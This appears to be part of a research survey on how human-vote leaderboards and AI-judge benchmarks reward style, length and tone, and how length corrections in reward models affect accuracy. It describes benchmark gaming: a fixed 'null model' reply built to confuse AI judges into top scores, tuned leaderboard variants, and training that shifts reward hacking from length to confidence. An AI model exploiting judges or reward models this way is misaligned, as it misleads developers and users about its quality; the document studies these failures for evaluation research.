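These win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers. If better models were also more cheerful, some of the advantage came from quality. But the regression does adjust for each model's strength, and positive tone still had a strong effect. With the full correction, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

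### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Meta had released Llama 4 earlier that month and advertised that Maverick, one of the new models, ranked second on the leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one that people could download. The experimental version gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. When the Arena team tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. The team said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to win human preference.

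The two versions came from the same model family, so the gap between them suggests how much a developer can gain by tuning for voters. Meta may have changed more than the presentation, so the gap can't be attributed to style alone. But tone clearly played a part, since the experimental version did worse when the regression controlled for emojis and sentiment.

Later that month, researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a broader criticism of Arena. They reported that a few large developers could test many private variants and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also found that developers of proprietary models received far more of Arena's data than developers of open models, which helped them tune their models to its prompts and voters. Many models had disappeared from the leaderboard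 without notice, which made the rankings less reliable. Cohere submits its own models to Arena, so it had a stake in the rankings.

Testing many variants can raise the published score in two ways. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high by luck. Collecting fresh votes would remove that error. But if the variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points more popular than the average one. That advantage would remain after fresh votes because voters do prefer that model. Choosing the top variant is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, and like any selection on approval, it can favour style or substance.

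The Arena team disputed several of the paper's figures and said that any developer could ask for private tests. In its FAQ, Arena still defends these tests, arguing that companies test many variants internally anyway and that Arena lets the public take part. Developers can test as many variants as they need, but only the released model's score goes on the leaderboard. Arena has a commercial interest in these arrangements because it sells evaluations to developers.

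Arena has since changed some of its rules. From September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes. The listing policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) restricts the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. These rules deal with lucky scores and with unreleased models like the experimental Maverick, but a developer can still choose the variant that pleases voters most and release it.

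### A leaderboard with different voters

In September 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, launched a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people chat with a model of their choice in Scale's application, which occasionally offers to compare that model's next answer with an unnamed competitor's. They can skip the comparison, but only before seeing the answers.

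Showdown's users may differ from Arena's. Scale verifies their identities, 88.6% have a college degree, and about 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons. Most of their prompts are everyday questions and conversation, while 12.4% involve coding and 4.0% involve reasoning.

These users also favoured long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also call a tie. Part of that gap could come from better models writing more.

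Scale's style control adjusts for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for Markdown alone raised OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from ninth to fifth. OpenAI's API often returned o3's answers as plain text, so voters may have marked it down for missing headings and lists. But with all three adjustments, o3 was still ninth.

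Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that a wait makes a model seem more thoughtful, but slower models may also give better answers. Adjusting for loading time could therefore underrate models that give better answers, just as adjusting for length can.

On Showdown, Claude models with extended thinking did better than the standard versions on difficult prompts, but there were too few of these prompts to affect the overall results much. Before any style adjustment, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second place. On easy prompts, both versions may have answered so well that more reasoning couldn't help, or users may not have noticed the improvement. Either way, presentation can influence the results more on a leaderboard with mostly easy prompts.

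### Whether individual voters agree with the ranking

One ranking for everyone may hide large differences in taste. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes in a public 2023 dataset. They compared each user's ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

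The correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of users. With Elo ratings, which update after each vote, it averaged 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people, and that Bradley-Terry scores may reflect differences in taste that Elo averages away.

Too few votes per user could also produce these results. The dataset covers 20 models, and users submitted 59 different queries on average, so a typical model appeared in only about six of a user's comparisons. If a model had an even chance of winning each comparison, there would be a 22% chance that it won at least five of the six or at most one. So two users with identical tastes could end up with quite different rankings.

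The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 is another reason for doubt. Both figures come from the same votes, so the gap must come from the scoring methods. Bradley-Terry can give extreme scores to a model that wins or loses nearly all of a few comparisons, while Elo's small updates keep such a model's score closer to the middle. The study's confidence intervals are narrow, but they are for the average across users, and each user's ranking is still noisy.

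Users probably want different things, as raters did in the studies of agreement with the user. A fairer test would be to split each user's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does.

### How Arena ranks models in late 2026

Arena still ranks text models by human preference by default, and it seems to apply style control to that ranking. In August 2025 Arena's operators switched the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, explaining in the changelog that style had different effects there. They described this as a temporary change for search, which implies that the text leaderboard already used style control. By April 2026 Arena was publishing text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

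Arena now corrects for other biases in the same way, by adding a term to the regression for each. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if an earlier reply in the conversation came from the same company. Arena doesn't say what causes the company effect, but style could play a part, since a model's answer may fit better after earlier replies in a similar style.

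LMArena found its style coefficients "fairly stable" between April and July 2025, but published the values only in charts, so current figures are harder to find than those from 2024. In a personal blog post, Andy Liu (2026) used the conversations released from that period to test how well style alone predicts votes. His regression used 11 features, including word count, formatting and rough measures of flattery and hedging, but no information about what the answers said.

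Liu's model ranked a randomly chosen winning result above a randomly chosen losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that success came from better models having a recognisable style, so he looked separately at models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. For these models, the figure was 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Using the identities of the competing models to predict the winner gave only 53%.

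Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models, but a figure of 58.5% is too low to support that. Two models with similar averages can still differ greatly in the quality of their answers to a particular question, and the better answer may also be longer or better organised. The flattery measure didn't predict votes, but it is a simple text score and may miss the kind of agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Arena data.

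Much of the variation in votes that style doesn't predict could come from chance or differences between voters rather than substance. Liu's regression scores 0.044 on a measure of fit called McFadden's R², and he says that about 96% of the variation is therefore unexplained. But this measure stays low whenever outcomes are uncertain. If every comparison had a favourite with a 65% chance of winning, even a perfect forecast of those chances would score only 0.07.

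### Approval and factual accuracy

In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. It uses direct checks of the facts in answers, while style control only adjusts for presentation that might hide errors. Arena extracted more than two million claims that could be checked on the web from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true.

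In the text comparisons, 87% of claims were true. Answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would lower that share.

Within each comparison, the answer whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins on factuality. Arena then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result:

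total loss = 0.75 × loss on votes + 0.25 × loss on factuality

Arena's standard leaderboard ranks models by human preference alone, and visitors have to switch on the factuality ranking, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). The factuality ranking uses a small technical penalty to keep its scores stable.

Models' scores for preference and factuality were only weakly positively correlated. Most of the top models by preference lost points as factuality got more weight. OpenAI's models tended to rise or stay level, and Anthropic's tended to fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

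Part of the weak correlation comes from how Arena defines factuality. An answer with ten claims, nine of them true, loses to an answer with a single true claim. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose, and it wins if its competitor's claims are mostly false. Voters who prefer the detailed answer with one small error may be choosing sensibly. Arena accepts this and describes its checks as pedantic. This is one reason it gives factuality only a quarter of the weight.

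Preference scores have climbed over time for nearly every developer, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's stayed about the same over the past year, and Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Voters' growing approval of Google's and Anthropic's models must therefore have come mostly from something other than a higher share of true claims.

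The gain needn't have come from style. Newer models may give more complete answers, follow instructions better or write code that works, none of which necessarily raises the share of their claims that are true. Longer answers could even lower that share by including more obscure facts.

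## What benchmarks scored by an AI judge measure

A new model needs weeks or months to collect enough votes on Chatbot Arena, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Researchers comparing ten versions of a training method can't wait that long, so they use a language model as the judge instead. One evaluation on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark of this kind, costs about $20, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024).

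Researchers quickly came to rely on AI judges to evaluate post-training methods. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists how 19 of these methods were evaluated. The main paper relied solely on AI judges for one of the nine methods from 2022 and 2023, and for seven of the ten from 2024.

### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 fixed instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares two answers presented in random order, the model's and one GPT-4 Turbo wrote earlier, and gives the probability that the model's is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate is 50% by definition.

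Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, and the opponent is an early version of GPT-4. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the two models' answers and picks one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". It judges each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score.

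Feuer and colleagues changed these steps one at a time. Changing the opponent or the judge's instructions had the largest effect, while leaving out the judge's own answer or the second judgement made very little difference. Replacing the prompts with questions from internet forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the ranking of the models. The judge may therefore be responding to qualities that have little to do with the subject, though the ranking may also have held because better models are better at most subjects.

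### Comparing answers at equal length

AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first, because human raters in its data also favored longer answers. But the benchmark was easy to exploit. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

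They therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. To estimate this, they fitted a regression to the judge's decisions:

log-odds that the model wins = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the model's general strength compared with GPT-4 Turbo. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder to win on, for example because GPT-4 Turbo is especially good at coding. The length term is:

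coefficient × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The tanh function makes each extra word count for less than the one before. A length difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and the value never exceeds 1. The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability that the regression predicts when the length term is set to zero.

For instance, a coefficient of 0.8 adds 0.61 to the log-odds of winning for an answer one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. If the judge gives that answer a 50% chance of winning, its chance at equal length would be 35%.

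Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes, but it estimates one length coefficient for all models. AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores.

Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the different instructions from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that they had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

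The length correction can be exploited too. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving whole only those that did well and were about as long as the opponent's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. Like Arena's correction, the regression also can't separate padding from extra words that make an answer more useful.

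### What agreement with human votes shows

Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the judge had probably favoured length more than Arena's voters did, because Arena's ranking at the time still included any preference its voters had for length.

Even a correlation of 0.98 leaves room for a large error on any one model. For 38 models, the formula is:

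rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (38 × (38² − 1))

Suppose two rankings agree except that one puts a single model 12 places too high, which pushes 12 others down by one. The squared differences in rank add up to 144 + 12 = 156, and the correlation is still 0.98. A paper about a new training method usually depends on the scores of one or two new models, which could be badly wrong without noticeably lowering the correlation.

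Agreement with voters also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures quality, because voters miss errors. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" and warn that its users may focus on surface features. If voters and the AI judge both like a confident tone, their rankings will agree more closely, whether or not confident answers are better.

Feuer and colleagues used eight leading models to compare Arena and Arena-Hard with LiveBench and Stanford's HELM, two benchmarks that check answers against known solutions.

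| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The preference-based benchmarks agree more with each other than with benchmarks that check answers. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.68 runs from about −0.05 to 0.94, so these differences could be due to chance. Correlations also tend to be lower among models of similar ability. That may partly explain why Arena-Hard matches Arena less well here than you would expect from its developers' claim of 98.6% agreement, although they also used a different measure.

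### Small models with large scores

In 2024 several teams reported that models with only 7 billion parameters had matched or beaten versions of GPT-4. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained one such model, Orca-2.5, in rounds. In each round the model wrote five answers to every prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo scored those answers and one of its own. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers with clearly different scores.

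The table follows their largest run, which used about 600,000 prompts. MT-Bench is another benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, which writes an explanation and then scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Round | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.8 | 6.88 | 1,174 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.53 | 2,795 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 7.42 | 2,782 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 7.21 | 2,539 |
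| 4 | 22.9 | 7.24 | 3,033 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 6.75 | 2,856 |
| 6 | 33.1 | 6.97 | 2,683 |

The final model still lost about two thirds of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Rosset and colleagues claimed only that it outperformed older versions of GPT-4. On raw win rates, it beat all three older GPT-4 entries on the leaderboard published by Dubois and colleagues. With length control, it beat only the June 2023 version, which scored 30.2%, while the other two scored 35.3% and 38.1%.

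Whether returns diminished depends on the benchmark. AlpacaEval scores rose in every round after the first, while MT-Bench scores peaked in the second round and ended almost where they began. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because MT-Bench has only 80 questions, which makes its scores noisier.

Answer length more than doubled in the first round and then stayed roughly level, so longer answers can't explain the later gains on AlpacaEval. The answers may have improved, or they may have picked up other traits that GPT-4 Turbo scores highly and that length control doesn't adjust for. In a smaller run, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six tests with known answers rose from 65.2% to 67.5%.

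Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, described their 7-billion-parameter model as on par with GPT-4. They penalised long answers during training and reported a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of the time, had 40.4% on the leaderboard in March 2024.

Lambert says the Direct Nash Optimization result did not hold up in real use against leading models. More generally, he says gains on AI-judged chat benchmarks don't carry over proportionally to Arena or to everyday use. He gives no measurements for either claim, but a 7-billion-parameter model as capable as GPT-4 should have done about as well in human votes.

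### When the judge is also the teacher

In the Direct Nash Optimization experiments, GPT-4 Turbo scored the training answers, supplied examples, acted as the opponent and judged the final comparison. The *AlpacaFarm* results suggest that a judge that also labels the training data can miss a decline that people notice.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with GPT-4o in all these roles. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, scored 41.4%. The 8B model's answers grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters, about twice the length of the 70B model's. The training runs date from 2024, and no humans judged the answers.

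When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o in scoring the training answers, but GPT-4o remained the judge, the gain fell from 13.6 points to 8.4. GPT-4o may have scored the answers more accurately, or it may favour models trained on its own preferences. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2026) that supports the second explanation. Li's measure of a judge's favouritism averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and 3% to 9% when another model in the same family had generated it.

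Tsai and colleagues qualify their result by noting that a Llama 3 8B model trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO, had also outscored Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, by 44.7% to 34.4%. A small model outscoring a larger one from the same family on this benchmark is therefore not by itself evidence of a better training method.

A judge's bias toward its own answers doesn't always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. But all five were large commercial models, and the test included no small model trained on a judge's scores.

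### A fixed reply that beat real models

Zheng and colleagues submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every question. The table compares its results with the best verified results in October 2024.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

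The reply was constructed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. The judge's failure is closer to a security flaw than to a preference for style, and a person would have rejected the reply at once. Fixed replies that merely praised their own accuracy and structure won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, and length control added almost ten points because the reply was short. An honest developer is unlikely to produce such a text by accident, so we can infer little about ordinary models from the result. But it shows that a reply with no quality can get a top score. Zheng and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could write replies that are harder to spot.

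### Errors, brevity and sarcasm

To find out what a judge penalises, Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their highest-scoring model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, and made one type of change at a time to the whole set. They inserted factual errors by hand and had GPT-4o-mini make the other changes. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results, using Arena-Hard's procedure.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
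|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

The losses are relative, so a model that scores 40 would fall to about 35 with the errors and below 2 with the sarcasm. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style more weight than factual accuracy.

The changes differed greatly in size, however. In the published example, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from documents. The wrong version changes one line in a long list of advice to recommend formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout, because GPT-4o-mini was told to be as rude and jeering as possible. Many people would reject that answer too. The concise version also lost content, since the instructions were to remove helpful tips and code comments.

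The experiment shows that this judge tolerates an error in a long answer, but not how a judge weighs style against factual accuracy. Measuring that would require stylistic and factual changes of similar seriousness, with people judging the same altered answers for comparison.

### What a "style" rating measures

In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues told judges to rate answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, scores on the criteria had these correlations with the overall score, averaged over four judges:

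| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The judges may have decided almost entirely on style. Or they may have shown a halo effect, forming an overall impression and then giving ratings to match. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did something similar when they marked answers to the wrong question as less factual.

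The judge's instructions make a halo effect more likely. They defined good style as varied, creative writing without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Yet the highest-scoring model's published answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", continues with list after list and ends by wishing the user luck. A judge that applied the definition should have marked this answer down. Style was also the last criterion, so the judge rated it immediately before giving the verdict.

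Feuer and colleagues' own factor analysis supports the same conclusion. They looked for common factors behind the five ratings in 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgements, and found that correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one general factor, which they called "quality". The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the style and correctness ratings. Good answers may often be both correct and well written, but when the ratings are this closely correlated, we can't tell which of the two decided the verdict.

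The 0.999 is therefore weak evidence that style drives AI judges. Tests that change an answer directly provide better evidence. The sarcastic rewrites show that tone can matter a great deal, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose a formatted answer over the same answer without formatting. Researchers could check for a halo by shuffling the criteria, or by having one judge rate only style while another gives only the verdict.

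### What DPO did to each kind of score

Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), which combines existing tests that have known answers. They used it to measure Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. Each model had first gone through SFT on one of three datasets.

| SFT data | Knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
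| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by half in one DPO run and more than doubled in the other two. Knowledge scores, which here include mathematics, coding and reasoning, fell slightly in all three. Changes in instruction-following scores were within the margin of error. Judged by Arena-Hard alone, all three runs would look like clear improvements.

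The drop in knowledge isn't inevitable, as the gains from Tülu 3's DPO stage showed. In Feuer and colleagues' tests, ORPO, another preference method, slightly raised the UltraChat model's knowledge score but lowered its safety score from 47.9 to 43.1.

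## What happens when style is taken out of the reward

If rewarding style limits how much training improves substance, removing style from the reward should make substance improve more. Studies that correct for length and formatting bias therefore test this causal claim, provided they also measure correctness after training.

In the earlier illustration, where quality and style varied independently, removing style from the reward without changing β would cut the KL divergence by 80% but leave the rise in quality the same. The answers would be plainer but no more correct. To gain extra quality, the developer would have to lower β until the policy moved as far as it did before.

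### Four corrections for length

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another has to score 4 points higher to break even.

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park and colleagues (2024) put a length term in the loss. If m is the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the chosen and rejected answers, the predicted probability of the rater's choice becomes:

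P(rater's choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m − α × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer)))

The policy learns less from a pair when the chosen answer is longer, because the length term already explains part of the choice, and more when the chosen answer is shorter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, at the optimum, the length term has the same effect as subtracting α × length from the reward.

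ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two output layers, or heads:

score during training = quality score + length score

Developers train the reward model to produce a length score that correlates with response length and a quality score that does not. They then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

A penalty with one coefficient assumes that each extra token biases the reward by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested that assumption by training a small network to predict an ordinary reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes even falling slightly. A straight-line penalty strong enough for short answers would therefore be too strong for long ones. They then trained the reward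 model further with this loss:

loss = ordinary preference loss + |correlation between the reward and the fitted curve|

The two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

The curve may also reflect real gains in information, since the first 100 tokens of an answer often add more than the next 100. Zhao and colleagues accept that people can have good reasons to prefer detail, but their method removes the link between reward and length whether or not those reasons apply.

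### Whether the answers improved

Zhao and colleagues compared three of these corrections with an ordinary reward model. They used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then ran DPO on the relabelled pairs. The table gives average answer length in tokens, the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model with GPT-4 as judge, and the score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions.

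| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: length | Win rate (%) | IFEval (%) | Gemma2-9B: length | Win rate (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 58.6 | 17.4 | 267 | 57.4 | 18.0 |
| Length penalty | 227 | 57.7 | 16.6 | 250 | 57.8 | 18.2 |
| ODIN | 244 | 58.9 | 18.6 | 214 | 58.0 | 17.8 |
| Fitted curve | 174 | 62.2 | 19.0 | 189 | 59.5 | 19.6 |

With the fitted curve, answers were about 30% shorter and GPT-4 judged them slightly better. The IFEval score rose by 1.6 points for both models, but that is only about nine of the test's roughly 540 prompts, and IFEval doesn't test factual accuracy. The length penalty and ODIN made little consistent difference to either score.

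The corrected reward model was also no better at predicting raters' choices overall. For Qwen, its total accuracy stayed at about 70%. Accuracy rose from 57% to 66% where raters had preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 81% to 74% where they had preferred the longer one.

Lamparth and colleagues describe the results for the other methods as mixed. In one of Park and colleagues' summarisation settings, the length term lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. ODIN's developers reported better answers at equal length, but when another group rebuilt the method, its answers won 28% of comparisons and lost 31% against answers from a model trained with an ordinary reward model, and were a fifth shorter.

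In at least one test, people preferred a model trained with a reward corrected for length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, this model won 57% of human comparisons with one trained without the correction, counting ties as half, and wrote shorter answers. This doesn't show that its answers were more accurate.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues did check accuracy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model minus the length penalty above. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

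They then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each model wrote its own answer and gave the likelihood that that answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer matched the known solution.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
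| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Correct answer given higher confidence than wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The last row is the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

Without the length penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage rather than RLHF in general. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When training can no longer raise the reward through length, it raises it through another feature that the reward model scores highly. They think that feature was confidence here. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to answers that express more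 confidence. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it, didn't change significantly.

The drop in accuracy is better established than this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and sounding surer doesn't by itself make a model get more facts wrong. The researchers didn't test directly whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these runs, or whether the penalised models refused to answer more often. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The researchers tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

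The strength of the penalty also matters. At λ = 4, the penalty kept answers about as long as they were before training. TriviaQA accuracy was 52%, but its interval of 47% to 57% includes the starting level. The clear harm came at λ = 8, when answers became shorter than the original model's. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against pushing answers below their original length than against keeping them from growing longer.

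Accuracy never rose above its starting level, so there is no evidence here that style had kept it from improving. But the experiment was unlikely to detect such an effect, because ordinary training on these chat prompts didn't improve TriviaQA scores either, and the DPO stage in Tülu 3 hardly changed factual recall.

### Why fixed answer pairs can't reveal the problem

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs, such as RM-Bench. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the set includes the true quality of every answer.

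A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, all normally distributed across the reference model's answers, and a correction removes length. At the optimum:

change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

Covariance is positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the reference model's longer answers tend to be better, removing length from the reward lowers quality. If they tend to ramble, removing it raises quality, and if they tend to hedge, removing it raises confidence. Quality didn't change in the illustration at the start of this section because these covariances were assumed to be zero.

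The covariances depend on the model the developer is about to train, while the test pairs usually come from other models. The proof therefore uses four reference models that differ only in their covariances. The reward model, the correction and the test pairs stay the same, so the test scores are identical in all four cases. After training, two models give better answers and two give worse ones. Another style feature has also shifted in one of the better models and one of the worse ones.

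Ranking tests also don't measure the size of the differences between scores. A correction that halves every difference leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

A developer can partly get around this if the test answers come from the reference model itself. Weighting those answers by exp(reward / β) gives an estimate of the outcome without any training, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

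### What 30 published remedies leave unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues checked whether the same gap affects published methods by retesting two of them on five reward models. Huang and colleagues' calibration fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Fein and colleagues' probe finds and removes a direction in the reward model's internal state that tracks length. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked one.

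The calibration passed the usual test by cutting the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, mostly because the calibrated models now tended to score shorter answers higher.

The researchers also measured how often the selected answer to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct, which tests more directly whether removing a length bias improves substance:

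| Reward model | Correlation with length before correction | Accuracy, no correction (%) | With probe (%) | With calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 0.30 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (RewardBench 2) | 0.03 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.02 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | −0.01 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | −0.02 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

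The one clear gain came from the oldest reward model, which had by far the strongest preference for length. We would expect this if length had been outweighing correctness in that model's scores. The four newer models had almost no such preference on these problems, so the probe had little to fix. But the calibration also removed nearly all of the old model's preference for length without improving its accuracy, so the probe may have removed something besides length. Fein helped run this comparison and also developed the probe, so he has an interest in the result.

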